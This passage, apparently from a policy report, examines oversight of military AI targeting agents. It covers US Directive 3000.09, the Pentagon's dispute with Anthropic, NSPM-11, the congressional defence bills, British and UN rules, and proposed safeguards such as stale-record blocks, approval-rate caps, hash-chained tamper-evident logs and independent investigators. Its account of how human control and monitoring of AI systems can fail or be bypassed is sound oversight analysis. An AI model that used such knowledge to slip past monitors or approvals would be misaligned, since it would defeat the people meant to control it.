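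Prosecuting someone for the old database entry would be harder. Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors would also have to show whose job it was to copy the 2019 note into the target database. No public account identifies anyone who had that duty.

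## Oversight rules for military AI agents

Oversight rules apply while the Pentagon is buying, testing and setting up a system, whereas courts and investigators deal with a mistaken shot after it has happened. The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons, so it may not apply to AI agents that only draft plans.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012 to reduce failures "that could lead to unintended engagements", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, attacks only targets that an operator has selected.) Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons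 Rules* that the directive has never clearly defined which levels are appropriate.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to Gallego (2026), a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the revised version is meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. Senior officials must review most weapons that choose their own targets, once before development and again before units receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

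Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revised directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the CIA, which has used armed drones, remained outside the directive, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent. The Pentagon has still said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

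The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that both selects and engages targets on its own. Maven does neither on its own. It recommends a building, a person approves the strike and a ship launches the missile. The directive also covers software that identifies and ranks targets for an operator, if that software is part of a weapon. It therefore applies to identification software in a Patriot battery, but may not apply to an agent that does the same job on a headquarters computer.

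Several proposals address this gap. CSIS wants the directive to treat software that commands weapons as a weapon. But its definition still requires the software to select and engage targets without a person, so an agent whose plans an officer approves would not be covered. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would cover weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, which is broader but still limited to weapon systems. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* goes furthest. It would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change."

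### The dispute with Anthropic

By contrast, the AI strategy of 9 January 2026 set the 30-day target for adopting new models and called for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its working methods around AI. Liang reports that on the same day, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February and blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of Maven.

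The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier who can change the terms. CSIS argues that the government should own such important software, so that a chief executive's decision cannot affect it. But a standard of "any lawful use" restrains the Pentagon only as much as the law does, and no American rule dealt specifically with tools that recommend targets. Anthropic's limits would not have filled that gap either. As far as anyone knows, a person approved the strike on Minab, so it did not involve a fully autonomous weapon.

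President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, settled the point in the Pentagon's favour, at least as policy. A company may no longer decide on its own to withdraw a model from military use, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, and that the memorandum cancels President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject. Commanders "remain personally accountable", according to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

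The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily introduced system into causing an incident, so that an ally would close its bases to American forces.

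### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon has been shrinking the offices that check the results of AI adoption while adopting AI faster. Its 2027 budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

The civilian-harm programme once employed about 200 people, including some 30 at a centre near the Pentagon, but former staff told ProPublica that around 90 per cent of the programme had gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. These teams would have mapped where civilians lived and checked the no-strike list months before the first strike. Their work might have exposed the error at Minab.

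The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and wants it to start work by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What Congress has proposed

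Congress sets such rules mainly through its annual defence act. The 2026 act included a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons and a framework for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. For the 2027 act, the two armed services committees took different approaches.

| | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the details | The Pentagon, within a year | Congress sets many of them in the act |
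| Human control | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervening | Supervision, a way to stop the system, and a fail-safe that allows manual control |
| Records | "Appropriate" requirements for auditing and tracing | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | A reporting programme that includes near misses | A store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

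The Senate committee's version is stronger because it leaves the Pentagon less room to decide what counts as appropriate. It would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Its phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly, described in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). But the committee's version relies on the testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut, to make sure that systems work against an enemy who adapts.

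Negotiators merged the two chambers' bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. The merged bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on deputy directors for the testing office and a trial of automated tools that protect the data of AI systems. Committee proposals often change or disappear in such negotiations, so neither column of the table should be read as a guide to the final law.

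### Britain and the talks in Geneva

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on "dependable" AI, in November 2024. The policy applies to AI throughout British defence, so it covers a planning agent whether or not the agent belongs to a weapon. This avoids the gap in the American rules. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of each system, and more senior people must approve the riskier ones. Each defence organisation also names a senior officer responsible for its AI. However, the policy is an internal instruction that the ministry enforces on itself and can rewrite.

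Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They have no agreed definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The talks had produced no binding rules by March 2026, when delegates met again, and the negotiating group was due to report to a review conference that November. The group's draft text describes weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A treaty based on that text would therefore do little about software that recommends targets to a person.

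### "The approval button alone"

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the House of Representatives that cannot pass bills, held a hearing on that gap on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports the witnesses' testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In Ukraine, AI had cut the time needed for some decisions from hours to minutes. Mysyshyn said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and may be supervising several systems. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when decisions are made that quickly, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement.

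Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate put too much weight on how autonomous a system is. He wanted lawmakers to consider whether the system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A statistical system can produce a very different output after a small change in its input, and investigators may struggle to reconstruct why.

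Mysyshyn's test concerns the moment of approval, and Chapa's audit could let an outsider find out whether the officer passed it. If the log shows that an officer approved 40 targets in ten minutes without opening a record, that is enough to establish that there was no human control, without a theory of what such control requires. Chapa's approach also explains why a tool that only recommends deserves oversight, since it can fail in all the same ways as one that fires.

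### The case for speed

Officers who resist more checks have a serious argument that delay also kills. The Scud at Dhahran and the drone at Tower 22 killed soldiers because nobody fired at them or sounded an alarm. Slow procurement can be deadly too, as at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived a day late. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 5,300 attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or some 170 a day, and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy".

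How much delay is worth accepting depends on the situation, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that an air defence crew pauses for a minute to check each target. In a quiet week the pause lets two more real missiles in every hundred get through, and each kills 20 people. The cost is

0.02 × 20 = 0.4 lives per real attack.

Suppose also that the check catches 80 per cent of mistaken shots, each of which would have killed 150 people on an airliner. The benefit is

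0.8 × 150 = 120 lives per false alarm.

The pause saves lives on balance if the share of alarms that are false is greater than

0.4 / (0.4 + 120) ≈ 0.3 per cent,

or about one in 300. During a mass attack, the same pause might let 50 more missiles in every hundred through. The cost rises to ten lives per real attack, and the share to 10 / 130, or about one in 13. So a crew could sensibly pause in the quiet week and not in the mass attack. A commander who wants to drop the check should have to say which situation the crew is in.

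The argument for speed is weakest for planned strikes such as the one on Minab, because a building stays in place while someone checks a newer image. It is also a weak objection to safeguards applied before or after the fighting, as most of those below are.

### Old data, hidden faults and broken links

Planning software could stop a target with an out-of-date record from going forward for approval until a named officer attaches a current image or signs an override. Before the Minab strike, the software only warned its users, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings. Each agent could also be required to pass on the record's date, so that "was a bomber base in 2021" does not become "is a bomber base" in a summary.

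Staff can review planned targets in advance, so the block would add to their work but hardly delay strikes on the day. It would not catch every error, because a recent record can still be wrong. Commanders in a hurry are the most likely to oppose it. According to ProPublica, critics of the civilian-harm programme already argued that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders' ability to adapt quickly. That concern is fair when a rule would stop a strike on a moving launcher, but much less so when it requires someone to check a building.

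The people on watch aboard the Gettysburg needed a different kind of warning because they did not know that their IFF was malfunctioning. Every screen that shows "no IFF reply" could also show whether the IFF equipment is working. When it is not, the software should not count a missing reply as evidence.

Equipment can't always detect its own failure, as happened with the Tornado's IFF in 2003. It is better to test it constantly on aircraft whose identity is certain. If a tanker that left the carrier ten minutes ago appears without a friendly label, something is broken. This check takes a crew almost no time, but a ship whose systems fail several times a day would need to show only the faults that affect a decision, or the crew would start ignoring them. Nobody openly opposes the idea, but the engineers and manufacturers who know about a fault gain little by publicising it, and security officers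 will worry that an enemy could learn of it.

Limits on what an agent may do when links fail are harder to get right. The gunship at Kunduz had lost its data link, and the crew that shot down Flight PS752 could not reach its command. Directive 3000.09 already prohibits semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact from choosing targets an operator has not already selected. A similar rule could let agents keep collecting data but stop them from changing an identity to "hostile", moving forces or readying launchers until the link returns.

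If losing a link disarmed a whole air defence unit, jamming that link would become an enemy's obvious first move. CSIS considers dependence on a link to an operator the main weakness of drones, and therefore favours giving them more autonomy. The best compromise is probably to suspend planned strikes when a link fails but let crews keep defending themselves against fast objects coming straight at them. That exception would still have allowed the Patriot crew that hit the Tornado to fire, so an isolated crew would also need narrower criteria for what counts as a missile.

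### Time to check, and tests before use

A limit on how many targets each officer may approve in an hour would work better than a required waiting period, because people may not use the wait to check. The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had plenty of time to check and did not use it. If a tool lets a team do six tasks in the time it once needed for one, the rule might allow three, leaving half of that time for opening the underlying records.

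This safeguard slows targeting the most, because it gives up half of what the tool gained. Commanders who want more targets will oppose it, and a strategy that requires monthly reports on how fast software reaches users, but none on how well users check it, also works against it. The Pentagon could recover the speed for planned strikes by assigning more officers, but an air defence crew can't do that, and its limit would have to be relaxed as an attack grows, for the reasons in the calculation above.

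Testing oversight under crisis conditions would show how much it can weaken. Organisers would plant errors in an exercise while a tired crew dealt with too many tracks, a severed data link and no working identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The crew of the USS Gettysburg had too little joint training before they faced a real crisis.

Such tests take weeks, which conflicts with the goal of adopting each new model within 30 days. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves. That is a good reason to test quickly, but not to skip tests. The crew can keep using the old model while testers examine the new one, so the delay only postpones the improvement. An update can also make a system worse,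 as the incomplete wartime change to the Patriot's clock code did.

### Logs, incident reports and outside investigators

Tamper-proof logs would let investigators see what the agents and the officer did. Strictly, the method makes changes detectable, not impossible. The software gives each entry a fingerprint, calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 40 = H(entry 40, fingerprint 39).

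H is a standard function that turns any text into a short code, and changing a single letter produces a completely different code. If somebody alters "hostile" to "possibly hostile" in entry 40, fingerprint 40 changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. The unit sends its latest fingerprint to an office elsewhere every minute, so that investigators can compare the office's fingerprints with the unit's. It must also send copies of the log, because investigators cannot recover a destroyed log from its fingerprints.

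The calculation takes a tiny fraction of a second, and a jammed unit could store its copies and send them later. American commanders refused data recorders for their Patriots in 1991 because they feared the recorders might shut the systems down. That fear was reasonable for a device added to a weapon in wartime, and building the log in and testing it from the start would address it. AI companies may now resist more stubbornly than commanders, since a complete record includes an exact copy of their model.

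Both committees want incident reporting, and both rightly include near misses. If one misidentification in 20 ends in a shot, a system that records only shots misses 95 per cent of misidentifications. A German warship fired at an American drone in the Red Sea ten months before the Gettysburg hit the Super Hornet. Reporting takes no time during a fight, but people will not report their own mistakes if their commander can use the reports to punish them. Reports therefore need the same protection as testimony to a safety investigation.

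The House committee's definition of an incident depends mainly on whether an AI system "causes" unintended harm. Palantir could say that the wrong data, not Maven, caused the harm at Minab, and the strike might never be recorded as an incident. A broader test would require only that AI took part in the decision.

An investigating body outside the chain of command is the most ambitious of these safeguards and the most likely to meet resistance. After Kunduz and Minab, commanders whose headquarters were involved controlled the findings. A permanent body could work like a civil accident board, with its own engineers, the power to seize logs and a duty to publish. It would need to send units a short classified warning within days and publish its report later, so that crews would not wait a year to learn that their IFF was unreliable.

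The investigative body would not slow down any decision in combat, though officers would lose time to interviews. The military would object that a public report can show an enemy where a system is weak, and that commanders expect to investigate and discipline their own people. Censors can remove such details from the report, and the body could leave discipline to the commanders. Congress would have to create the body by law and fund it separately from the Pentagon, because otherwise a defense secretary could do to it what the 2027 budget request would do to the testing office.
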